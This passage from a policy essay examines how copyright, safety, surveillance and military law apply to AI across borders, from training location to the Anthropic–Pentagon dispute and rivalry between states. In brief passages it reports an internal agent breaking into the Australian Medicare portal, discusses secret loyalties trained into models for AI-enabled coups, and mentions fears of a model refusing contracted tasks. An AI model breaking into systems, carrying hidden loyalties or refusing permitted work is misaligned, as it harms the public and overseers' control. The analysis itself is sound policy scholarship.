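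So Britain may have the disadvantages of both policies. A strict rule on training discourages developers from training in Britain, and if they avoid it by training abroad, it doesn't get British photographers much money. Small British companies that can't easily work abroad suffer most.

### Courts that apply their own law anyway

The Delhi High Court was less willing to treat the location of the servers as decisive. ANI, an Indian news agency, accused OpenAI of training ChatGPT on its reports without permission. OpenAI replied that its servers were outside India and noted that Getty hadn't pursued its training claim in similar circumstances.

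Remfry & Sagar's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026) explains that the court rejected this objection in July 2026. The court treated storage on American servers as one step in a process that also included taking ANI's reports from India and producing answers for users in India. Otherwise, the court reasoned, a company could evade Indian copyright law by moving that step abroad.

But ANI gained little from the decision to apply Indian law. The court refused to order OpenAI to stop before the trial. It provisionally found that storing news reports for training was "fair dealing", which Indian copyright law permits. This was partly because OpenAI had used the reports internally and ANI hadn't shown it had lost any subscribers. ANI had also offered OpenAI a licence for $7.5 million, which suggested that money could make up for any loss. A country can therefore apply its own law to training abroad and still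 allow the training.

The court's argument about evasion could also apply too broadly. Developers collect text from websites in nearly every country, so if collecting text from a country were enough of a connection, almost every copyright law in the world would apply to every large training run. The Indian court also relied on the answers ChatGPT gives to people in India, which is a much narrower connection because a developer can choose where to offer its service.

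Songwriters have sued Suno, an American AI music company, in several countries. Music Week's *PRS For Music joins Koda in Danish legal action against Suno* reports that the German rights organisation GEMA won a first ruling in Munich in July 2026, and that similar organisations are suing in Denmark and Canada. The Danish case concerns how Suno operates its service as well as how it trained its models, so the songwriters could win because of the music Suno sells to Danes without the court deciding whether Danish law covers training in America.

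### The European condition on sales

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. That law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them, unless the copyright owner has objected, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. According to recital 106, developers need this policy wherever the copying took place. The stated aim is to stop developers from gaining an advantage in Europe by applying lower copyright standards elsewhere.

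Recitals are part of the explanatory introduction to an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital can't create a duty by itself. Article 53 requires developers to have a copyright policy, but it does not make copying in Ohio an infringement of European copyright. Suppose a photographer in Lyon puts a notice on her website and an American developer ignores it when training in Ohio. She would probably have to sue over the copying under American law, but the European Commission could fine the developer for failing to have a proper policy.

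A good argument for the European rule is that it protects companies that respect authors' objections from competitors that don't. The photographer may also lose work in France because of images the model generates there, so the EU is regulating something with effects at home. And the developer can avoid the rule by selling somewhere else.

Trade law has dealt with similar conditions before. In the 1990s the United States blocked shrimp imports from countries that did not require fishing boats to use nets that let sea turtles escape. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges accepted that such a measure could be lawful in principle, noting that the turtles also swam in American waters. But they ruled against the United States because it had applied the ban unfairly, for instance by negotiating seriously with some countries and not others. The judges upheld a revised version in 2001.

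A fishing company, however, can limit the special nets to boats that supply the American market, while an AI developer can't easily remove the Lyon photographer's pictures from the European copy of a finished model and leave them in the American one. It would have to train a second model or leave her pictures out of the model it sells to everybody. Europe's choice about copyright can therefore affect what Americans and Indians can use, although they had no vote on it.

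The photographer also has some protection in America. Under the Berne Convention, a treaty that nearly every country has joined, the United States must generally give foreign authors the same copyright protection as its own. So even if American law allows the training, it doesn't treat her worse for being French. This differs from selling an untested model to a country that can't run its own tests, because America has working courts and has made its own choice about authors' rights.

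It still seems reasonable for the EU to set conditions on access to its market, but forcing developers to retrain their models needs a stronger justification than requiring them to pay. The EU could instead charge developers for selling models in Europe and give the money to authors. The charge would raise some of the same objections, but developers could pay it without changing the models they sell elsewhere.

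### Safety laws

Which activity a safety law should regulate depends on the danger. A rule on sales makes sense if the danger is that customers will misuse a model or that the model will give bad medical advice. But theft and accidents can happen before a developer sells anything. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal was an internal model, so a rule that applied only to models on the market would not have covered it.

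California's Senate Bill 53 avoids this gap by placing duties on the developer. It defines a frontier developer by the amount of computing used for a model it has trained or started to train, and doesn't mention where the training happens. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from theft. A San Francisco company that trains in Abu Dhabi therefore has the same duties as one that trains in Oregon.

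The definition doesn't mention the developer's nationality either, so a Chinese company might also qualify. California can fine a company with an office or money in the state, but it can do very little to a laboratory in Hangzhou that posts its weights online for anyone to download.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The governor negotiated changes that brought the Act closer to California's law. The original wording would have covered a model trained in Malaysia if New Yorkers used it, but not one that the developer kept out of New York, even if a thief later used it to attack a bank in Manhattan.

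Most safety laws also depend on how much computing went into a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk above a threshold of 10^25 operations (Ansari, 2026). *Beyond Training*, the same paper, lists several ways to build a powerful model below such a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, or letting the model do more computing each time it answers.

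A developer might also train a model in one country and fine-tune it in another. If each country counted only the computing done on its own territory, the developer could stay below both countries' thresholds. California avoids this problem by adding the computing used in later fine-tuning to the total for the original training run.

### American data centres in the Gulf

In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a huge data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI and several partners plan to build part of it, called Stargate UAE. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said American companies would operate the data centres.

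The security requirements that Gulf buyers had to accept mostly concern keeping the chips away from China, and they don't replace American law on other activities at the data centre. American labour inspectors have no authority there, and neither do the local officials who would enforce limits on noise or water use around a data centre in Texas.

Following looser local rules when training a model abroad is defensible if the people living nearby accept those rules in return for investment. But the Emirates have no elected parliament with full legislative powers, so their government's agreement is weaker evidence of public acceptance than the agreement of a government answerable to such a parliament.

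No general federal law required safety tests for frontier models when the two governments made the deal, so American developers weren't avoiding such a requirement by training abroad. State laws matter more. If OpenAI trains a frontier model in Abu Dhabi, California's law still requires it to have a plan for protecting the weights. But Californian officials can't inspect the data centre without the Emirates' permission, so they would have to rely on what the company tells them unless the two governments agreed on inspections.

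The American government had to approve the export of the chips, and it used that leverage mainly to protect American technology. It could easily have also required the buyers to admit independent safety inspectors, or the developers to report serious accidents to both governments.

### Chinese companies and rented chips

The Chinese developers who rent American chips in Southeast Asia don't avoid a safety rule by training there either. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese company that trains a model in Malaysia has to follow them if it offers the model to the public at home, but not if it sells only abroad. The EU's rules have a similar gap.

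For a long time American law restricted rented computing much less than chip sales. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that suppliers might need a licence if they knew a customer would use the chips to train a model for a company headquartered in China, and that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A Chinese company could still rent chips in Malaysia to train a civilian model, such as a shopping assistant.

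In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to this kind of rental. The Bureau went ahead with its own rule in November, despite the doubts about its authority.

The case for restricting chip rentals depends on what the American government fears. If it is worried about the chips themselves, renting is safer than selling, because the chips stay in Malaysia and their owner can cut off a customer that breaks the rules. But renting is nearly as risky as selling if the concern is the models trained on them, since the customer can copy a trained model and take it home before the owner cuts off access.

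Data centre operators could at least check who their customers are. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim to make American computing providers verify the identity of customers who develop advanced AI, much as banks check theirs to prevent money laundering. These checks are more practical for training than for everyday use, because a training customer usually rents many chips for a long time, while millions of people may send a finished model short questions. But a Chinese developer could rent through a company in another country, so the operator would also have to find out who owned its customer.

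Malaysia has its own reasons to want such checks. Its people supply the electricity and water for the data centres and get rent and some jobs in return, but the finished model may leave the country without any Malaysian official knowing what it can do. If someone then used it to attack a neighbouring country, Malaysia could probably say truthfully that it hadn't known. Basic customer checks under Malaysian law would make it harder for anyone to use the country in this way, and Malaysia could adopt them without sharing Washington's view of China.

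American companies can train models in Abu Dhabi on a scale that the United States tries to deny to Chinese companies in Malaysia. Concern about the Chinese army justifies much of this difference, as it does for chip sales. The difference is harder to defend when a Chinese customer wants to train a model with no military use and would let an independent inspector confirm that.

### Distillation

A developer can also use a foreign rival's work without renting chips abroad, by distilling the rival's model, which means training its own model on the rival model's answers. This can be much cheaper than training a model to learn the same skills from raw data. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, and the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

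In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It said they had exchanged more than 16 million messages with the model through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, but it was also in the best position to see the traffic.

Copyright probably gives Anthropic little help. American courts require a human author, so an answer that Claude wrote by itself may have no protection. Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to use Claude's answers to build competing models, but those terms would be hard to enforce against a company in China.

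Critics say it is hypocritical of American developers to object when others train on their models' answers. The developers trained those models on other people's books, articles and pictures, often without asking, and defended this as "fair use", which American copyright law permits. Their ban on training on the answers applies to American rivals too, so they distinguish mainly between their own work and other people's, and only partly between home and abroad.

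American developers can reply that the Chinese companies used false accounts. Deception is wrong whoever does it, and it is a good reason to close the accounts. But the developers' own methods weren't always honest. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) describes a California federal judge's 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. He accepted training as fair use where Anthropic had obtained the books legally, but he did not excuse its downloading of more than seven million pirated books. Anthropic later settled the case for $1.5 billion.

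A more promising reply is that a distilled model competes directly with the original, while a chatbot trained on a novel doesn't replace the novel. An American appeals court gave some support to this distinction in September 2026, in a case about an AI tool for legal research. ROSS Intelligence wanted to compete with Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters, which refused to license its material. ROSS then got training material that another company had based on Westlaw's summaries of points in court decisions.

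According to Legal 500, the court held that ROSS's use of Thomson Reuters' summaries was not fair use. ROSS had used them for the same purpose as Thomson Reuters, and it didn't need them because the court decisions were freely available.

A company that trains a chatbot on Claude's answers uses them to make a competing product, so someone could consistently condemn distillation and still defend training on novels. But the objection to using work to make a competing product also counts against some of what American developers do at home. An image generator can replace a stock photograph, and a chatbot that summarises the news can replace a visit to a newspaper's website. A judge who ruled for Meta in 2025 warned that AI output could flood the market for the works used in training, and that this might defeat a fair use defence in a case with better evidence.

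The ROSS decision leaves a lot open, because ROSS's tool found passages in court decisions and didn't write new text, and the appeals court distinguished the case from disputes over generative AI. The court also counted harm to a possible market for licensing training data. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) finds this reasoning hard to reconcile with the two Californian decisions of 2025, in which the judges refused to count such harm. If other courts follow the appeals court, American developers will have a better argument that distillation harms them, but authors will also have a better argument against the developers.

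Developers also say that distilled models may lack the safeguards of the original, so a foreign government or a criminal could use them more freely. That is a serious reason to stop a company from copying dangerous skills, but it doesn't justify forbidding a French start-up from using Claude's answers to train a harmless translation tool that competes with Anthropic.

American developers could be consistent in two ways. They could accept that anyone may train on what others publish or sell, including a model's answers, and object only to fraud and danger. Or they could insist that training requires permission, and pay authors on the same terms they expect from rivals. DeepSeek has partly adopted the first position. In January 2025 it released its R1 model under a licence that lets anyone use the model's answers to train other models, though that wouldn't excuse using false accounts to get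 Claude's answers.

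## Surveillance and weapons: who the limits protect

Governments also use AI directly on foreigners, to read their messages or choose targets for weapons. People can be affected without buying or training a model, and most will never learn which company supplied the one used on them. In February 2026, Anthropic's attempt to limit such uses led to a public fight with the American military. The company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance at home, though it supported lawful spying abroad. It also refused to let Claude run fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human, and that limit applied everywhere.

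### What Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, so that it could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But these terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, as Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

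In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and weapons. Those two limits were only promises in a contract. Once Claude was running on military systems, Anthropic couldn't see what anyone asked it or switch it off.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive gave different reasons for the two limits. He called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values" and said the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble those records into a picture of anyone's life. He thought fully autonomous weapons might eventually be critical to national defence, but that today's models were too unreliable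 to run them.

Amodei had also privately told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. This concern is about the model's behavior, so it applies to foreigners as well.

### The ultimatum

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude as both dangerous and essential.

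Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving some six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran.

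### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists Anthropic's two limits as "red lines" and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit. But the contract lets the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes". The contract's first version ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information.

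Three days later, the parties added stronger wording. The system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and another clause prohibits deliberately tracking them with personal data the government has bought. For Americans, this covers much of the gap in the law that Amodei had described.

In American surveillance law, a "US person" is mainly a citizen or a lawful permanent resident. A French student in Ohio on a visa is neither, so OpenAI's clause doesn't protect her. Amodei's phrase "mass domestic surveillance" probably would, because "domestic" refers to a place. But Lin describes Anthropic's restriction as one on surveillance of Americans, and on that reading it doesn't protect her either.

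The contract relies on existing American law to protect people abroad. But the Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services. For now, that requirement may protect foreigners more than anything else in the contract, since much of the NSA's work is spying on them.

### Two courts and two laws

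Anthropic challenged the designations in San Francisco and Washington on 9 March. Later that month, Lin blocked the government's measures in the San Francisco case, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the first of the two laws.

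By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's model. Lin also doubted that officials had ever feared sabotage. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case for it, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. But Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions and accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the majority held that this law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon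 reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the Pentagon thought the contract allowed.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could, in theory, supply updates. WPXI's *Appeals court judges appear to be divided over Pentagon's legal dispute* reported that the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, had called the designation a "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

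The Pentagon can therefore still remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in their military work, while other agencies are free to buy it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive since 2018.

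The majority's reasoning seems less of a threat to OpenAI than to Anthropic, because OpenAI had agreed to all lawful purposes and the Pentagon had less reason to expect a refusal. This is so even though OpenAI has more control over its models than Anthropic had over Claude on military systems, since OpenAI runs its own safety software around them and can update it.

Neither court had to decide whether foreigners deserve the protection that Anthropic wanted for Americans. Anthropic's legal argument relied on a distinction between American and foreign companies. In its petition for a rehearing, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic complains that the majority took a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" and extended it to every government contractor. That argument would be little help to a harmless French supplier with the same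 terms.

### Who should decide

The Pentagon can make its case without claiming that Anthropic is disloyal. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that decisions about war should stay with officials who are accountable to the President and the public; Amodei was not elected. Commanders also have to know that a tool will work during an operation, and Katsas took seriously the danger that an overly restricted model might stop unexpectedly.

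Anthropic agrees that the military makes military decisions. It claims only the right of any supplier to turn down a job, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another company. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, so one company's refusal does not seem to amount to a veto. But if every leading developer insisted on the same limits, together they would have something close to a veto.

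The two sides also disagree about how much Anthropic prohibits. According to Freedom Bunker, Michael told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms exclude battlefield management and weapons development. Amodei mentions only the two exceptions, and the record in San Francisco supports his account of Anthropic's position by the end of the negotiations.

Neither company has a mandate from the people its models might be used on. But outside the United States the Pentagon doesn't have one either, so its argument from accountability is weaker there.

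### Why surveillance at home may be worse

The argument for a special limit on domestic surveillance starts from a government's power over people at home, where it can jail its critics. Democracy also depends on citizens, journalists and opposition parties being able to find out about abuses and remove the government responsible. Mass surveillance at home, unlike most mass surveillance abroad, can allow a government to stop them before they succeed, and so destroy the means of ending the surveillance.

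In the 1960s the FBI bugged the hotel rooms of the civil rights leader Martin Luther King, and in 1964 it sent him recordings with an anonymous letter that he understood as a suggestion to kill himself. The FBI could follow only a limited number of people this closely because agents had to listen to the tapes, and AI would remove much of that limit.

The argument should appeal to the Pentagon's supporters as well. They rely on voters to control the military, so they have good reason to protect voters from a government that could intimidate them. They may answer that American law already protects voters. Amodei's example of purchased data is a fair reply, because the purchases are legal.

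But the argument only shows that surveillance at home is worse than surveillance abroad. Someone can accept that and still want limits on both.

### Objections from abroad

A government that has no police in another country may still be able to hit it with missiles. Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014, "We kill people based on metadata." Metadata here means records of who contacted whom and when. He added that the government didn't do this with the records it was then collecting on Americans' phone calls. He meant to reassure Americans, but his remark also shows that surveillance can get a foreigner killed. An American whom the government wrongly suspects usually gets a lawyer and a trial.

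This counts against the idea that a government has little power over foreigners, at least in places where it uses force or passes names to the local police. The point is weaker for a peaceful country with an independent government. The NSA can do little to a dentist in Lisbon, though it can help put her on a list that stops her from flying to Boston.

Surveillance endangers democracy mostly at home, but a dentist abroad has as much interest in her privacy as a dentist in Ohio and loses as much when she is watched.

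AI also removes a practical protection that foreigners used to have. Intelligence agencies did not have time to read most of what they collected, and many messages needed translators, but a model can read them all in almost any language. Amodei argued that AI had made the laws on domestic surveillance outdated, and many of the rules on foreign surveillance are even older.

Defenders of foreign intelligence can point out that it also benefits some foreigners. In March 2024 the United States warned Russia that extremists were planning to attack large gatherings in Moscow, about two weeks before gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall there. Agencies also sometimes have to search many messages because they don't yet know who the plotters are.

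These are good reasons to search foreign messages for signs of an attack, but they don't justify keeping a profile of everyone in Portugal. A company's terms could let an agency use its model to look for specified threats but prohibit the agency from compiling files on whole populations. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published such a limit for people abroad. The Pentagon would probably object to one even more strongly, since it would restrict the core work of some intelligence agencies.

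### How American law draws the line

The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution protects "the people" against unreasonable searches. In 1986 American drug agents and Mexican police searched two homes in Mexico belonging to René Verdugo-Urquidez, a Mexican citizen whom the United States was holding for trial. The agents had no American warrant. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that they hadn't needed one. Chief Justice William Rehnquist took "the people" to mean members of the national community and others with enough connection to the country.

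Justice William Brennan argued in dissent that if the United States expects foreigners abroad to obey its criminal law, it should obey its Constitution when it investigates them. This is a strong objection to the search, because the government wanted to put Verdugo-Urquidez in an American prison, but a weaker one to ordinary spying, where the United States doesn't claim that the people it listens to must obey it.

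Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, after Senate investigators exposed the FBI's treatment of Martin Luther King Jr. and other domestic spying. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, lets the government require American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners it reasonably believes are abroad. A special court approves the general procedures but not each target, and there were roughly 290,000 targets in 2024.

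The government may not use Section 702 to target Americans, but it can keep messages they exchanged with a foreign target, and the FBI can search those messages later under certain conditions. So weak protection for foreigners also exposes Americans who write to them. This gives Americans a self-interested reason to care about foreigners' privacy, and it is a problem for any company that tries to limit surveillance at home while helping with mass surveillance abroad.

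Much US intelligence collection abroad falls under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981. No American judge reviews this collection when the targets are foreign. OpenAI's contract requires compliance with FISA and this order, so the contract adds little protection for foreigners.

European pressure led to some improvement. In 2020 the European Union's Court of Justice struck down an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, partly because Europeans had no effective way to challenge American surveillance. President Biden responded in October 2022 with Executive Order 14086, which required agencies to consider everyone's privacy, whatever their nationality, and to collect only what was necessary and proportionate. The order also created a complaints process for people in approved countries, but the review body belongs to the executive branch and doesn't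 tell complainants whether anyone spied on them.

European governments won these safeguards because American companies wanted European data. Countries with less to offer may not get approval, though their citizens' communications are just as private. A president can also revoke the order without asking Congress.

### How European courts draw it

Reporters Without Borders and a group of journalists challenged the law that let Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, monitor foreigners abroad. Germany's constitution reserves some rights, such as freedom of assembly, for "all Germans", but it does not limit the right to private telecommunications to citizens. In May 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court held that this right binds German authorities even when they listen to foreigners in other countries.

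The German judges accepted that protection abroad could differ from protection at home, and that the BND could in principle go on collecting communications in bulk. But they required parliament to limit the purposes of collection, protect journalists' sources and lawyers' clients, and set up independent oversight. Parliament passed a new law in 2021. Germany shows that a government can run a foreign intelligence service and still recognise that foreigners have rights against it, though secrecy makes it hard to tell how well the new oversight works.

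The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar result by a different route in *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023). An American living in the United States and an Italian living in Germany complained that British intelligence might have intercepted their messages. Britain replied that it owed them no duty of privacy under the European Convention on Human Rights because they were outside its territory. The court held that their location didn't matter because any interception, searching and reading would have happened in Britain, and it found that Britain had violated their rights.

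The British case left open what happens when a government intercepts messages abroad. AI makes that gap more important. If a model does most of the reading, an agency could run it in a data centre in another country, as developers already do with training, and argue that nobody had read anything at home. That argument would be harder to make in Germany, where the duty depends on whose officials are spying, not on where the computers are.

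Neither ruling binds American agencies, but the section 702 programme resembles the British case because American companies hand over the data in the United States. A judge who reasoned as the Strasbourg court did would therefore find the surveillance subject to American duties.

### Autonomous weapons

Anthropic's reason for its weapons limit is reliability, which matters wherever a weapon is used and whoever it is aimed at. A drone can mistake a farmer's shovel for a rifle in Texas or in Yemen. Amodei wrote that he would not put "America's warfighters and civilians at risk", but American weapons are mostly used in other countries. A limit based on reliability would therefore mainly protect people who live there.

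The limit is also temporary, since it loses its main justification once the models are good enough. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon with research on reliability, but said it had not accepted. He also thought such weapons needed oversight that doesn't exist yet.

The Pentagon can reply that a machine's reliability should be compared with that of soldiers, who also shoot civilians when they are frightened. If the machine makes fewer mistakes, Anthropic's concern about reliability becomes an argument for using it. Since 1980 the American navy has had guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because sailors may be too slow. An error rate that is tolerable on an empty sea would be terrible in a crowded market. Officers understand those conditions better than a software company does, but Anthropic probably knows more about how Claude fails. Both kinds of knowledge are necessary,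 so it is a pity that the two sides failed to agree on joint research.

Under OpenAI's contract, the Pentagon may not use the company's models to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law or Department policy "requires human control". That policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. So the clause by itself may not prohibit much.

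OpenAI relies more on technical arrangements. Its models stay in the cloud, and it says fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the weapon itself. Cloud-only access is a real obstacle for a drone that has to keep flying when the enemy jams its radio, but less of an obstacle for a weapon with a dependable connection. OpenAI says its safety software and staff would also prevent such a use. It adds that the contract holds the Pentagon to today's rules even if the government later relaxes them.

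Some people object even to autonomous weapons that work perfectly, because they think a machine should never decide to kill a person. That objection applies everywhere too. Another reason for a limit is stronger at home, because soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd of their own people, and a government with autonomous weapons wouldn't need their cooperation. This could justify an extra rule against using such weapons on a country's own population, just as the danger to democracy justifies an extra rule on domestic surveillance, but unreliable weapons would still endanger foreigners.

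### Europe's military exemption

The EU's AI Act avoids these disputes by exempting, in Article 2, AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a government or a private contractor. If an army later gives such a system to the ordinary police, the Act then applies.

The exemption treats Europeans and foreigners alike because it depends on the kind of government work. A French intelligence service is exempt from the Act whether it watches people in Paris or Mali. Any objection to the exemption must therefore rest on something other than a double standard between home and abroad.

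Recital 24 justifies the exemption partly on the ground that EU treaties leave national security to each member state. This explains why the EU didn't write the rules, but not why a French or German system should have none. A program that can't reliably read a worker's mood can't reliably read a suspect's either, and a mistake may harm the suspect more.

According to the recital, international law is also a more suitable framework for military systems. That is a better reason, since the law of war already forbids attacks on civilians and protects people of every nationality. Safety rules written for an office would also often make no sense on a battlefield. But the law of war sets no accuracy standard for targeting models and doesn't cover domestic spying in peacetime.

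The recital also mentions the operational needs of national security. An intelligence service can't publish a description of every system it uses, but it can show those systems to an inspector with a security clearance. Several European countries already have bodies that inspect secret surveillance. National parliaments could give those bodies the power to test AI systems and apply the Act's bans to their own intelligence services without waiting for the EU.

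## Rivalry between states: dominance, sabotage and a common authority

Within a country, it is a crime to seize the government by force or to burn down a laboratory because its work is frightening. Someone who fears the work should go to a court or regulator that the laboratory must also obey. Writers disagree about whether these norms should apply between states competing to build frontier AI. Some want democracies to become much stronger than all other states, some expect governments to sabotage one another's AI projects, and others want an international authority that would make both dominance and sabotage unnecessary.

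### Coups with fewer helpers

Coup plotters have so far needed many people to cooperate. In August 1991 hard-line officials detained the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and sent tanks into Moscow, but the coup collapsed within days, partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, because a small group would not have to persuade soldiers and officials to go along if machines could do their work.

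A head of state could insist on AI systems that obey him personally, even when he breaks the law. Someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model. The army could then test the model, find nothing wrong and put it into weapons that later obey somebody else. Or a few people could keep the best models to themselves and use them for planning, hacking and weapons design, while everyone who might resist has only weaker ones.

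Nobody is known to have attempted a coup using AI, so the best evidence is the record of coups that failed because too few people cooperated. The remedies resemble the checks in a constitution. Developers should train models to refuse to help with a coup and let outsiders search the models for hidden loyalties. Governments should buy AI from several companies and make sure that their own overseers have capable AI too.

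The paper is mainly about power inside a country. But it treats a coup as dangerous because people can't protect themselves from an unchecked ruler, and that would be just as true if the ruler were a foreign government.

### The case for a democratic lead

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and keep rivals from doing the same. The coalition would use the technology to gain "robust military superiority" and share the benefits with countries that supported it. He hoped that even its worst adversaries would eventually prefer those benefits to competing with it. He thought the result might be an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the advantage they had when the Soviet Union broke up.

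Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the military argument in "The Free World Must Prevail", part of *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to compress decades of weapons research into a short time. He cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world but lost the ground war in about four days to opponents whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead.

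If one country must dominate the others, most people would rather it had elections and independent courts, but it isn't clear that any country will. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, who thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If China stays close, an American attempt to pull far ahead may only make both countries hurry.

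### People who have no vote

Elections mainly protect those who can vote in them. Britain had an elected parliament throughout its rule over India, but Indians had no say in choosing it. In 1943 perhaps three million people died in a famine in Bengal, while the government of India answered to London. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that no major famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press, because a government that must face voters usually acts in time. If he is right, Bengalis would probably have been safer with votes of their own than they were relying on British voters.

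Whether a country is democratic at home is some evidence about how it would treat foreigners, but being democratic doesn't give it a right to rule them. A defender of the democratic lead may answer that foreigners can consent. Poland's government, for example, might well welcome American superiority over Russia. But an ally can normally change its mind and leave, which it can't do if the leading country is so strong that nobody can refuse it anything.

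A defender could also say that the lead is only for protection. This is a better argument, and it has a precedent in the balance of power, which the eighteenth-century lawyer Emer de Vattel described as an arrangement in which no state can lay down the law to the others. Such a balance achieves roughly what the rule against coups achieves inside a country, without requiring a world government. It permits democracies to build enough strength to stop an autocracy from dominating them, but not to seek dominance themselves. Amodei's coalition could serve either protection or dominance, depending on how large its lead became and whether it gave the lead up.

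The lead might also endanger democracy at home. A government racing a rival has good reasons to put its best models in one secret project and give few people access. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns against such exclusive access. Amodei recognised the danger in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), where he compared democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which the body needs but can be attacked by. In September 2026 he went further and called for a global slowdown in developing advanced models, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). President Trump, who supports continued development, said the United States can't allow China to take the lead.

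Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the question of whose instructions the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) will follow. AGI here means AI that can do roughly what people can. The project that builds it first must decide, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If progress then sped up enough, that board could end up with more power than any government has now. A democracy that wanted to reassure foreigners could give some of them seats on the board before the outcome was known and while their agreement still mattered.

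### Growing without conquering

A country might also come to dominate without threatening anybody. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which describes itself as speculative, considers whether the country leading in AI could become far richer than everyone else combined.

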